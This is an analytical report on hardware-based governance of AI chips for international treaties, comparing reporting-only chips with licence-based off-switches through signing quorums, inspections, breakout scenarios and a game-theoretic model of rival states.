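Giving each state its own key would not solve the problem of missing chips. A state could declare 10,000 chips lost, move them to a hidden data center, and secretly license them with its own key. The other states would want proof that it had not done so, which is as hard to provide as proof that a manufacturer has never signed a restrictive update. If each license required two of three signatures, the cheating state would need an accomplice.

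### Extending old rules without a rival's consent

Aarne and Petrie's scheme for updating on-chip rules avoids part of this dilemma by requiring different numbers of signatures for different decisions. A new set of rules needs signatures from all the "approvers," a small group of major states or blocs, so a majority cannot impose a restriction on one member. Each set of rules expires, but any one approver can extend it, so a state can refuse to sign the next version without shutting down everyone's chips.

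If decisions must be unanimous, the approver least worried about AI effectively decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group takes longer to agree. Small states could share one approver's seat, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of vetoes.

The easy extension also makes secret double signing possible. Suppose three blocs agree to halve the permitted size of a training run, and all three sign the new rules. One bloc also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and keeps using those rules in some of its data centers. The signatures are valid and the chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist, so they still allow the larger runs, which the other blocs' chips no longer permit.

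To prevent this, the blocs could require two signatures for an extension. But any two blocs could then refuse to extend the rules and demand concessions from the third. Some people might welcome this, Aarne and Petrie note, for example to make a leading AI power share its benefits, but the bloc facing the demands would probably call it blackmail.

Chips with rollback protection could instead attest to the version of the rules they are running. This would expose double signing on any chip that reports. The cheating bloc might still claim that some chips were lost on the way to a data center.

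Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers or dates everything it signs. The processor would not sign two versions that covered the same period. They leave the details to future research. A second copy of the key outside the processor would defeat the arrangement, so the other blocs would have to watch the approver create the key.

### A guaranteed minimum of computing

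Another safeguard, the baseline ruleset, limits what chip users can lose through a refusal. It permits small clusters of chips and approved workloads, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because nobody could revoke these permissions.

Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips that serve models to users might run on the baseline all the time, with licenses needed mainly for developing new models. If 80% of a country's AI chips served approved models, a foreign government that refused to grant licenses would stop only the other 20%. This would hurt the country's AI developers, but a bank that used an approved model could keep using it.

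The designers would have to get the baseline right at the start, because they could not reliably force owners to install corrections later. But even a sound rule can quickly go out of date. To enforce a limit on cluster size, for example, the chip would check that it belonged to a small cluster with too little outside bandwidth for many such clusters to train a large model together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results in distributed training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. A bandwidth limit that looked safe before this result might have been a hundred times too loose afterwards.

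Permanently approving a model carries a similar risk, since people may not discover what it can do until long after its release. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. A state that could approve its own workloads could exempt itself from the common rules, but if every approval needed the consent of all the states, a rival could keep a valuable model off the list and so retain the power to stop that model from running.

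Aarne and Petrie think a baseline might make states more willing to accept a quorum in which they had no veto. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also expect early versions of flexHEG to lack a baseline because it is hard to build. States that signed an early agreement would therefore have the least protection against coercion.

### Security processors from both sides

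Shared keys are of little use if one bloc has built a secret way around them. For blocs that cannot trust a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, with each side designing and making one. Both would follow the same specification, and everything going in or out would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock down.

This protects well against a backdoor that lets one side cheat or steal data, because the backdoor would not work on the other side's processor. States outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as the blocs did not conspire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cost of the security features might rise from about 5% to 10% of the device's cost, which seems affordable for an important treaty.

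The matching rule gives no protection against sabotage meant to stop the chip. Because the chip locks when the two processors' outputs differ, either bloc could build in a hidden trigger that makes one processor produce a wrong output. The rule is in effect a two-out-of-two quorum built into hardware. Letting the chip run when either processor approves would remove this danger, but then one compromised processor could approve anything, as with a quorum of one.

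Three processors that decide by majority vote could tolerate one saboteur. The third would need a maker independent of both rivals, but the rivals lacked such a trusted party when they were dividing up the keys. Any of these arrangements also needs a component to compare the outputs, inside an enclosure that all sides trust.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build each other's enclosures, but not each other's security processors, since the maker could leave a flaw in the license check and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

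### Could a mutual veto be useful?

Aarne and Petrie see a possible benefit in a rival's power to stop a state's chips, which this report has so far treated as a defect. If AI progress gave one state a large and growing lead, the others might fear for their security and be tempted to attack while they still could. A veto would let them instead threaten to withhold licenses unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology.

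In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing licenses. A narrower veto would apply only to new kinds of frontier training runs or to much larger deployments of existing models. It would not disrupt hospitals and banks, but it would be harder to build because the chip would have to detect what was new about a training run.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They compare it to "mutual assured AI malfunction," a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Withholding a license would be a less dangerous way to deter a rival than bombing a data center.

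The benefit of a shared veto depends on a state's position in the AI race. American companies own far more AI computing power than Chinese ones, so if every chip needed both countries' signatures, China could stop roughly 14 times as much of its rival's computing power as the United States could, by Epoch AI's estimates. The veto would therefore give China valuable leverage, and the United States would be reluctant to grant it. The treaty could not easily confine that leverage to AI, because a state that could stop most of its rival's chips could demand lower tariffs as easily as slower training.

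Fear of retaliation might keep both sides from refusing to sign, but only if their chips would stop working at about the same time. Suppose again that the chips hold between one and two weeks' allowance. A state could wait until its own chips had just been renewed and its rival's had a week left, and then stop signing. Even if the rival retaliated at once, the first state would have a week in which only its own chips worked. In that week, 100,000 chips that each did 10^15 operations a second could complete about 60% of a 10^26-operation training run.

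Renewing the licenses in small batches would shrink this advantage. If each state renewed a tenth of the other's chips in turn, neither could get far ahead before the other noticed. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for voluntary commitments, with two parties taking turns to bind a few devices at a time so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had secretly learned to bypass the check could refuse to sign for others, keep its own chips running, and face no competition. A mutual veto therefore makes a successful bypass more valuable, and each state would have to be confident that its rival did not have one.

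### How a rival could check for hidden switches

China could not confirm from Nvidia's denial alone that the H20 had no hidden switch. To rule one out, a suspicious state would have to examine the design, watch the factory and test the finished chips.

An open design lets each side look for features that have no legitimate purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest open-source projects as possible starting points, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for security hardware and seL4 for software. They doubt that commercial security modules are good enough, because companies rush products out and design them to resist attackers weaker than a hostile state. Commercial modules may also depend so heavily on a company's secret designs that other manufacturers could not copy them.

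The finished chips might still differ from the approved design. Aarne and Petrie would therefore lock some of the factory's machines to that design, so that changing it required authorization from an international representative. Each major bloc could keep someone on site at all times. Security processors would travel in tamper-evident packaging to different testing facilities, chosen at random and not run by the manufacturer. Intelligence agencies could earn rewards for finding ways to corrupt the process.

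The last check is the random sample of one finished device in 1,000. Inspectors would compare some of these with the design under a microscope. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes similar audits, partly to make sure that nobody can use the security blocks to stop legitimate work.

If a batch of 1,000 chips has been altered, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie give the right percentage, but in a footnote they wrongly describe its formula as the chance that the sample includes no altered chips, which is about 37%.

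The odds of catching a saboteur depend heavily on how many chips were altered and on whether inspectors recognize an alteration when they see one. The last column assumes that they have a 10% chance of recognizing each alteration they see, independent of the others.

| Altered chips | Sample includes at least one | Inspectors recognize at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
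| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

This is fairly reassuring about coercion, because a threat to stop 100 chips would not frighten anyone. A saboteur who wanted to threaten an economy would have to alter many more and would probably be caught. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, which would make sabotage harder still. If the rival received a quarter of all production, the saboteur would have to alter about 4,000 chips to get 1,000 of them into the rival's data centers. The chance that the sample included an altered chip would then rise from 63% to 98%.

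Sampling would not cost much either. For a million devices at an assumed $30,000 each, destroying one in 1,000 would cost $30 million, or 0.1% of their total value.

The assumption of independence is weak, because if inspectors miss a well-hidden switch in one chip, they will probably miss it in the next hundred. Sampling is good at finding a few chips that differ from the rest. If a designer has hidden a switch in every chip, every sample will contain it, and inspectors can find it only by noticing that part of the approved design has no good explanation.

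Most of this scrutiny concerns the security processor, which is small and could be open. The AI chip beside it may have 80 billion transistors and a design that its maker refuses to publish. A trustworthy security processor could block a remote command to the AI chip, since all outside messages pass through it. It could not stop a timer already inside the AI chip, so a state that feared such a timer would have to examine that chip as well or make its own AI chips.

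## What happens when a state openly breaks out of an agreement

Location checks, tamper sensors and inspections help other states catch a member that is hiding something. In a breakout, a state abandons the agreement openly. It might expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same day. Everyone then knows about the violation, so better reports from the chips add little. How soon the state can gain something from the violation matters more. An off-switch can delay that gain, which a reporting-only chip cannot do.

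Scher and Thiergart expect a state that violates a ban on large training runs to do it secretly. This seems likely for a government that wants to keep trading with the other parties. But a government might break out openly if it thought a few months of unrestricted training would give it a decisive lead, or that its rival had already cheated. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions Russia, which suspended its participation in the nuclear arms treaty New START and accused the United States of not complying.

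### Leaving with notice

Most arms-control treaties also let a member leave lawfully after a notice period if it cites "extraordinary events". The United States used this right to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The limits still apply during the notice period, which gives the other members time to prepare or negotiate. North Korea, for example, suspended its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the notice period ended.

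Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty that limits the computation in a training run, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead of a hypothetical country outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build. A member that breaks out with its data centers already running would not need those four months to build.

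*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the state would have to remove its large chip clusters under supervision and help the other parties certify that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. A government that has decided to break out would presumably refuse to do this.

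The commentary therefore suggests two arrangements that depend less on the departing state's cooperation. One is a license that several states must approve, so the others could stop a departing state's chips. The other is to put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where the remaining parties could confiscate or destroy it. The second arrangement would work even with reporting-only chips, but a major power seems unlikely to keep its best computers where a rival could seize them.

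### What the state has on the first day

A state that breaks out of a licensing agreement can keep using its governed chips until their licenses run out. It chooses when to break out, so it will probably do so the day after a renewal. It may also have older chips without controls and factories that can make more.

The state's engineers also no longer need to hide their work on the locks. Some of their methods would work on only one chip at a time, such as modifying its circuits or disturbing them during a license check. Others could unlock every chip at once by exploiting a weakness such as a design flaw, a stolen signing key, a broken signature method or a backdoor added at the factory. The engineers may have practiced for years on a few chips that the state reported as broken.

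The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is meant mainly to resist secret non-state projects, so it could succeed at that and still fail against a state that breaks out of an agreement. A state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already have the tools and experience for physical attacks.

Public estimates of what a state could do are vague. Petrie and Aarne doubt that current protections would stop a state, as do Scher and Thiergart, but neither pair estimates how many chips a state could unlock in a day.

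### How much computing would a license take away?

In this illustrative example, a state has one million governed chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is about 5% of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026, close to the share that Chinese companies own. A *chip-day* is one chip running for one day. At 10^15 operations a second, a chip-day provides 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 1.16 million chip-days.

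If the chips only report, they all keep running, and the state gets 180 million chip-days in 180 days.

Now suppose the chips need licenses, and each license has 30 days left. The state gets 30 million chip-days before the licenses expire. Its engineers unlock 1,000 chips a day from the start, so by day *t* they have unlocked 1,000*t* chips. Between day 30 and day 180, the unlocked chips provide 500 × (180² − 30²) chip-days, or about 16 million. The total is about 46 million chip-days, a quarter of what the state would get from reporting-only chips.

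If the engineers find a flaw on day 60 that frees every chip, the state gets 30 million chip-days in the first month, about 1 million in the second and 120 million in the remaining four, for a total of about 151 million.

| Type of chip | Chip-days in 180 days | With 200,000 uncontrolled chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting-only | 180 million | 216 million |
| Licensed, 1,000 unlocked a day | 46 million | 82 million |
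| Licensed, and a flaw frees all of them on day 60 | 151 million | 187 million |

The unlocking rate matters most. A state that unlocks 100 chips a day would get 32 million chip-days, and one that unlocks 10,000 a day would get 156 million. The time left on the licenses also makes a large difference. The state would get 23 million chip-days with 7 days left and 102 million with 90 days left. The parties can set the license length in the treaty, but they can only guess how fast a rival's engineers will unlock chips.

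The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year. By that measure, losing three-quarters of its computation would put the state roughly a year behind. If it also had 200,000 uncontrolled chips, it would be about eight months behind. With the flaw on day 60 and no uncontrolled chips, it would be only six or seven weeks behind.

However, the licenses would not keep the state below 10^26 operations, because a million chips could do that many in about 28 hours. The next table shows how long the state would need for larger amounts of computation, again with 1,000 chips unlocked a day and no flaw.

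| Computation wanted | Reporting-only chips | Licenses with 30 days left | Licenses with 7 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million chip-days (8.6 × 10^26 operations) | 10 days | 10 days | 78 days |
| 30 million chip-days (2.6 × 10^27) | 30 days | 30 days | 215 days |
| 60 million chip-days (5.2 × 10^27) | 60 days | 247 days | 326 days |
| 100 million chip-days (8.6 × 10^27) | 100 days | 375 days | 431 days |

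A license does not delay work that the state can finish before the license expires. A treaty that relied on licenses to slow a breakout would therefore need short ones, at least for states with many chips. But short licenses make honest owners more vulnerable to outages.

The example leaves out the difficulty of using unlocked chips together. After 100 days, the state has 100,000 of them, but some may be damaged or unreliable. Chips that fail at random slow down a large training run because the others have to wait for them.

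### Older chips and new factories

A license check cannot stop a chip that doesn't have one. In the example, the 200,000 uncontrolled chips provide 36 million chip-days whatever happens to the governed chips, which is more than twice what the engineers gain by unlocking 1,000 chips a day.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, based partly on chipmakers' records. They think it could find nearly all of the chips, because a few large companies own most of them and keep them in a limited number of data centers. Owners might then return some chips to the manufacturers, who could add the new controls. But Aarne and Petrie consider it quite difficult to prove that a government has no secret data center, particularly since governments can press companies to falsify records.

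Even if nobody recalled the older chips, their share of total computing power would shrink as companies bought new ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites Luke Emberson and David Owen's finding that the computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that rate continued, every new chip had a license check, and no old chip wore out, uncontrolled chips would make up half of the total after ten months and a sixth, as in the example, after about 26 months. A treaty that slowed the production of AI chips would also slow this replacement.

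Aarne and Petrie argue that a state bound by on-chip rules cannot suddenly abandon them, because it cannot rewrite the rules alone. A state that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing chips without the rules, but they expect other states to have a chance to react.

The example supports them for the first few months. A state that made 1,000 uncontrolled chips a day from the start would gain about 16 million chip-days in 180 days. If its factories needed 90 days to switch over, it would gain only 4 million. But after two years of production at the same rate, it would have 730,000 uncontrolled chips.

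These production rates are assumptions, and China's actual prospects would depend on how many chips Huawei can make and how well they perform. Huawei's chips would have an off-switch only if Beijing agreed to include one. Other states would then need inspectors in the factories to notice if production changed, and a state breaking out of the agreement would expel them.

Foreign suppliers could still slow production. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that a treaty might deliberately keep it that way. The other parties could then withhold machines or memory after a breakout. Withholding them would be just as useful in an agreement with reporting-only chips.

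### Would the delay give others time to respond?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one six months ahead of the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. Gan doesn't model an open breakout, but the same reasoning applies, except that the leader loses no time detecting it.

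At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up. It needs the extra time because about 80% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader's work, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. Both durations come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the model's numbers as illustrative.

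The leader's time to respond shrinks even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that resumes training after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7. If the countries start with equal computing power but the follower is still six months behind, it needs 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. A treaty could slow this decline by limiting the number of chips as well as the training runs.

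Licenses could give the leader more time. In the simpler version of Gan's model, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the initial ratio of this learning to the follower's own research. A 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lag give *u* ≈ 3.9 and *δ* ≈ 13%. Gan also assumes that a quarter of the computing power supports research at half the speed, so if licenses cut the follower's computing power to a quarter, as in the worked example, *u* would double and the catch-up time would rise to about 16 months.

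Halving the share that the follower learns from the leader has almost the same effect in this formula. Protecting research secrets better might therefore gain as much time as an off-switch, without letting any government stop another's chips. The two measures could also complement each other.

The network between the chips could also delay a state that breaks out. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in small groups, of 128 for instance, with so little bandwidth to the outside that many groups could not efficiently train a model together. The chips could still run trained models to answer users' questions. The state would have to install new network equipment before it could start a large training run. This might take less time than unlocking a million chips, but the state could not skip it by finding a flaw in a license check.

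The value of four extra months would depend on how other countries respond. A country that had kept its staff and data centers ready might restart its own training within weeks. It could perhaps build a new data center in that time if it matched the fastest construction so far, although Finke puts the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months. UN sanctions could easily come too late, since the first ones against Iran came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance.

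Governments might also decide not to restart. In Gan's model, the leader restarts only if the strategic position it would recover is worth the extra cost and the added risk of catastrophe. Restarting is worthwhile with Gan's baseline payoffs. But in the AI Futures Project's much more dangerous scenario, Gan calculates that a race from the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower advance. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

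When states join a treaty because they fear advanced AI, their threat to resume development becomes less believable the more they fear it. They would need another response, such as an embargo or sabotage of data centers in the state that broke out, and extra time could help with either. Extra time could also help a government that wanted to avoid a military attack, because negotiators would have longer to bring that state back into the treaty.

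*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as a test case for enforcement, and suggests penalties that include revoking computing licenses. The case also shows that governments can fail to use the time they have. They had almost four years between the withdrawal and North Korea's first nuclear test, but imposed UN sanctions only after the test. A lock on AI chips might give them less than a year to respond.

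### When the lock also stops the other side

The example so far assumes that the other states can use their own chips freely, which may be false if everyone's chips need shared approval. Suppose two rivals each have a million chips, and every license needs both signatures. When one breaks out, it will presumably stop signing, so its rival's chips will stop too. If both unlock 1,000 chips a day, each gets about 46 million chip-days in 180 days, so the off-switch slows both equally.

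A license check can give an advantage to the state that breaks out, because that state is likely to be better prepared. If it found a flaw in the check beforehand and used it on the first day, it would get 180 million chip-days, about four times its rival's 46 million. With reporting-only chips, both states would get 180 million.

Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of a one-sided failure like this might make an agreement based on on-chip rules unacceptable to major states.

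An emergency key that each state could use to free its own chips would solve this problem, but it would also let any state break out at once. If there are three parties and any two can approve a license, the two that remain can keep licensing each other and refuse the state that broke out. Each would get 180 million chip-days, compared with 46 million for the state that broke out. This is the most favorable case for an off-switch, and it requires a third party that both rivals trust to stay independent.

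Reporting-only chips avoid a one-sided lock, but they leave every member of the agreement with unrestricted computing power, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang." If the agreement collapsed, all members could immediately use this power for training methods they had banned as unsafe. None would start with a large advantage, but the resulting race could be extremely fast.

### Stolen chips

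Thieves usually lack most of the advantages a state has in a breakout. A criminal group that steals 10,000 reporting-only chips can disconnect them and get 1.8 million chip-days in 180 days, enough for one and a half training runs of 10^26 operations. If the chips instead have the license check from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, they lose their remaining allowance when the thieves unplug them. If the group then unlocks ten chips a day, it gets 162,000 chip-days in the same period, enough for about 14% of one such run.

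Both the group and the state in the earlier example unlock 0.1% of their chips each day, but the license check cuts the group's computing by a factor of 11 and the state's by a factor of four, mainly because the state keeps 30 days of licensed use. A real criminal group would probably also work more slowly, because it would have fewer specialists and need to buy equipment discreetly. It would have no chip factory, and every extra month would give the police more time to find it.

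If a state found a flaw that unlocked every chip of a certain type and the method leaked, thieves could use it too. They would have no reason to install an update that fixes the flaw.

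## Which design rival states could accept in a treaty

Before signing a treaty, a government has to judge whether its rival would later gain by breaking it, and whether it might want to break the treaty itself. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable with reporting-only chips than with chips that enforce the rules.

### A model of two rivals

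In the model, two major states or blocs have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep to the limits or *defect*, secretly breaking them to get ahead. When the other side finds out, it drops the limits too, and both race. The race ends either with one side dominant or with a catastrophe that ruins both, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI systems.

The model has four quantities:

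- U(C) is the value to each state of continued cooperation, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If it is 2, a state considers winning twice as good as cooperating.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

A state gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe, so the first defector can expect a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). The agreement is stable if this payoff is less than 1.

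With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the first defector's chance of winning must be below 0.74. In other words, a state would need odds of almost three to one to make defecting worthwhile. With U(W) = 2, the limit falls to 0.56, little better than a coin toss. (The paper's main text calls 1.5 a minimum for U(W), but the argument needs it to be a maximum, as the appendix has it.)

These inputs are rough. The 10% risk of catastrophe starts from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than the future as a whole. They think U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they have. The decision would also depend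 on the beliefs of a few national leaders, who might be much less worried than the researchers.

The paper also says, wrongly, that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The threshold should be 1 − 1/U(W), because a defector that is certain to win, barring catastrophe, expects U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than 1 only if P(doom) exceeds that value.

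| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe that always deters defection | Threshold in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The error matters most when the prize is large. If U(W) is 4 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, the paper's threshold implies that no state would defect, but a state with more than a 36% chance of winning would gain by defecting. The error does not affect the 0.74 and 0.56 limits, which come from the correct formula.

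### Why a secretly defeated lock is so dangerous

Aarne and Petrie favor reporting-only chips because they expect them to keep the chance of winning low for a state that breaks the treaty. Suppose the chips report daily and one state starts a forbidden training run on Monday. Its rival knows by Tuesday and can start its own run, since its chips can't block it. The first state has gained about a day, so its chance of winning stays close to even.

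If the chips enforce the limits, a state that has secretly defeated the lock can start just as quickly, but its rival may need months to free its own chips. This *one-sided lock failure* could happen with on-chip rules that bind everyone or with licenses that both rivals must sign.

A state can test a way of defeating the lock on a few of its own chips before it decides whether to defect. This weakens an argument that supporters of enforcement might make, that a state is unlikely to defeat a good lock. Suppose the state has a 10% chance of finding a method that works, and a 90% chance of winning if it does. Its overall chance of winning is 9%, far below the 74% that would make defection worthwhile, but it can wait to defect until a test succeeds. Its chance of winning is then 90%, and defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2. If the method fails, the state stays in the agreement and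 loses little.

The chance of defeating the lock matters when a state decides whether to sign. Suppose a government thinks it could never defeat the lock but its rival might. If the rival succeeds and defects, the government's expected value falls from 1 to 0.135. A race between equals without any treaty would be worth 0.675, so the government would rather race than sign if it thought its rival had more than about a 38% chance of defeating the lock. Below that, it would still sign, but it would prefer a stable treaty with reporting-only chips.

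The rival could not easily calm this fear, because it has no obvious way to prove that its laboratories have not found a method. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. This would help the parties find and fix flaws, but a state that found a flaw first could keep it secret.

### When enforcement would be better

The main drawback of reporting-only chips is the compute overhang, which would let a race start as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger may discourage defection. In their model, increasing the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30% raises the limit on the defector's chance of winning from 74% to 95%.

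However, a treaty that is less likely to collapse is not necessarily safer, because the risk also depends on how dangerous the race after a collapse would be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reporting-only treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing and the race that follows has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk is 3%. If a treaty with enforcement has a 20% chance of collapsing but leads to a slower race with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is 2%.

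The case for enforcement is stronger if breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive. For example, a state might use a very capable model to disable its rival's defenses before the rival could respond. Reports would reveal the violation too late. A state with reporting-only chips could try this at any time, without first having to defeat a lock. Aarne and Petrie accept that reporting alone would be unstable in this situation, but in April 2025 they did not find the situation particularly plausible.

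That judgment depends on what existing models can do, since training a new one takes longer than a few hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as further training. The later a treaty comes, the more likely such models already exist, and the better off-switches and usage licenses look compared with reporting-only features.

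O'Gara and colleagues defend licensing on different grounds, arguing that the ability to enforce rules would make each side more confident that the other was complying. In the model, this confidence matters even when the agreement is formally stable. With U(W) = 1.5, P(doom) = 0.1 and a 70% chance of winning for the first defector, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.945, but a state whose rival defects first gets only 0.405. A state should therefore defect first if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that its rival is about to defect. That threshold rises to 41% if the first defector's chance of winning is 60%.

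Locks would reduce this suspicion only if both sides trusted them. Frequent reports could also reduce it, and a state that stopped believing the reports could still use its own chips.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model treats losing the race as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather live under a powerful rival than be destroyed by AI. They also admit that correcting this assumption could make defection somewhat more tempting. The effect can be large. If losing is worth *L*, the agreement is stable when (1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × *L*] is less than 1. The table shows how high a defector's chance of winning can be before the defector gains by defecting.

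| Value of winning | Value of losing | Limit with a 10% risk of catastrophe | Limit with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 74% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 93% |
| 2 | 0 | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 48% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 41% | 62% |

If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0.3 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state would gain by defecting even at 50–50 odds of winning. Reporting-only chips could not make such an agreement hold, because between equal rivals they can at best keep the odds even. It would hold only if penalties were strong or both sides feared catastrophe more.

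The model also assumes that any violation ends the agreement. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection or secretly study ways to defeat the chips, and its rival might not want to abandon the treaty over either. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an offender could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. This leniency would help a treaty survive accidents, but it would also make it less risky to commit small violations, such as hiding a few hundred missing chips.

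A more serious problem for the comparison between designs is that the rivals may not start equal. A quick response removes the advantage of moving first, but not that of already being ahead. Suppose the leading state has an 80% chance of winning a race even if both sides start on the same day. With U(W) = 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with these odds might still join, but it would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe at more than 17%, or more than 37.5% if winning were worth 2.

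The weaker state could offer concessions, such as letting the leader keep a higher limit on computing power, and it has good reason to, since racing would be worth only 0.27 to it. But it would also have reason to worry about how long the leader would stay. Suppose the leader joins because it puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, which makes racing worth 0.96. If safety research during the treaty lowers that risk to 10%, racing is again worth 1.08, so the leader would want to leave, and with reporting-only chips nothing would prevent it from doing so.

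The weaker state might therefore want an off-switch that the leader would refuse. China and the United States are roughly in this position today, because American companies own much more AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart add that the United States might not need an agreement in the short term if it could keep its lead through strict export controls and very good protection of its AI models. An American government that believed this would have little reason to accept a Chinese veto over its chips.

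The rivals may also want different promises. Aarne and Petrie expect the weaker state to prefer a *balance-of-power guarantee*, which would stop either side from getting far ahead. The leader would prefer a *sovereignty guarantee*, under which it could keep advancing but would promise not to threaten others, for instance by developing technology that could undermine their nuclear deterrents. The weaker state would have to bargain early, before it lost its leverage.

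A treaty limit on each side's total data-center computing power or on training runs would not necessarily require an off-switch. Tracking the chip supply chain could verify the first limit, and chip reports could verify the second. A sovereignty guarantee would be much harder to verify with either chip design, because inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system.

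### A draft treaty with inspectors and a joint off-switch

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies mainly on inspectors. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would check how the owners used them.

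The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each country could veto new training in the other's data centers without controlling the other's chips. If China ignored an American veto, the United States would know, and American chips would still work. The veto therefore avoids the danger of locks failing on only one side.

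The draft also lets the parties use an off-switch, which would allow the council to disable chips remotely when nobody could verify compliance. But the council can act only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an order to disable its own chips, and the off-switch would be useful only against other countries.

Its effect would also depend on the engineering, which the article does not specify. A stop command would need the consent of both council members, whereas a license that the council renewed by consensus would let either member stop the other's chips by refusing to renew it. Negotiators could easily agree to "remote deactivation" while holding opposite ideas of who would have the power to stop the chips.

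Inspectors could start long before suitable chips were available. According to the draft's commentary, on-chip monitoring that could resist a competent state will probably take another two to five years to develop. Scher and Thiergart likewise think physical access can often substitute for immature technology. They describe inspectors counting chips, installing cameras and rerunning part of the declared work to check it against the records. Rerunning the work would require a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order."

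The training limits would be harder to accept than any of these checks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, was trained with about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. The authors acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Reporting-only chips would suit the early stages, since governments could agree to report their computing power before they agreed to limit it.

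### Licenses as a pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives licenses a larger role. A "national regulator or treaty body" would set each chip's computing allowance and could pause dangerous training by refusing to renew licenses. A global chip registry, production quotas, export controls and identity checks for cloud customers would support the licenses.

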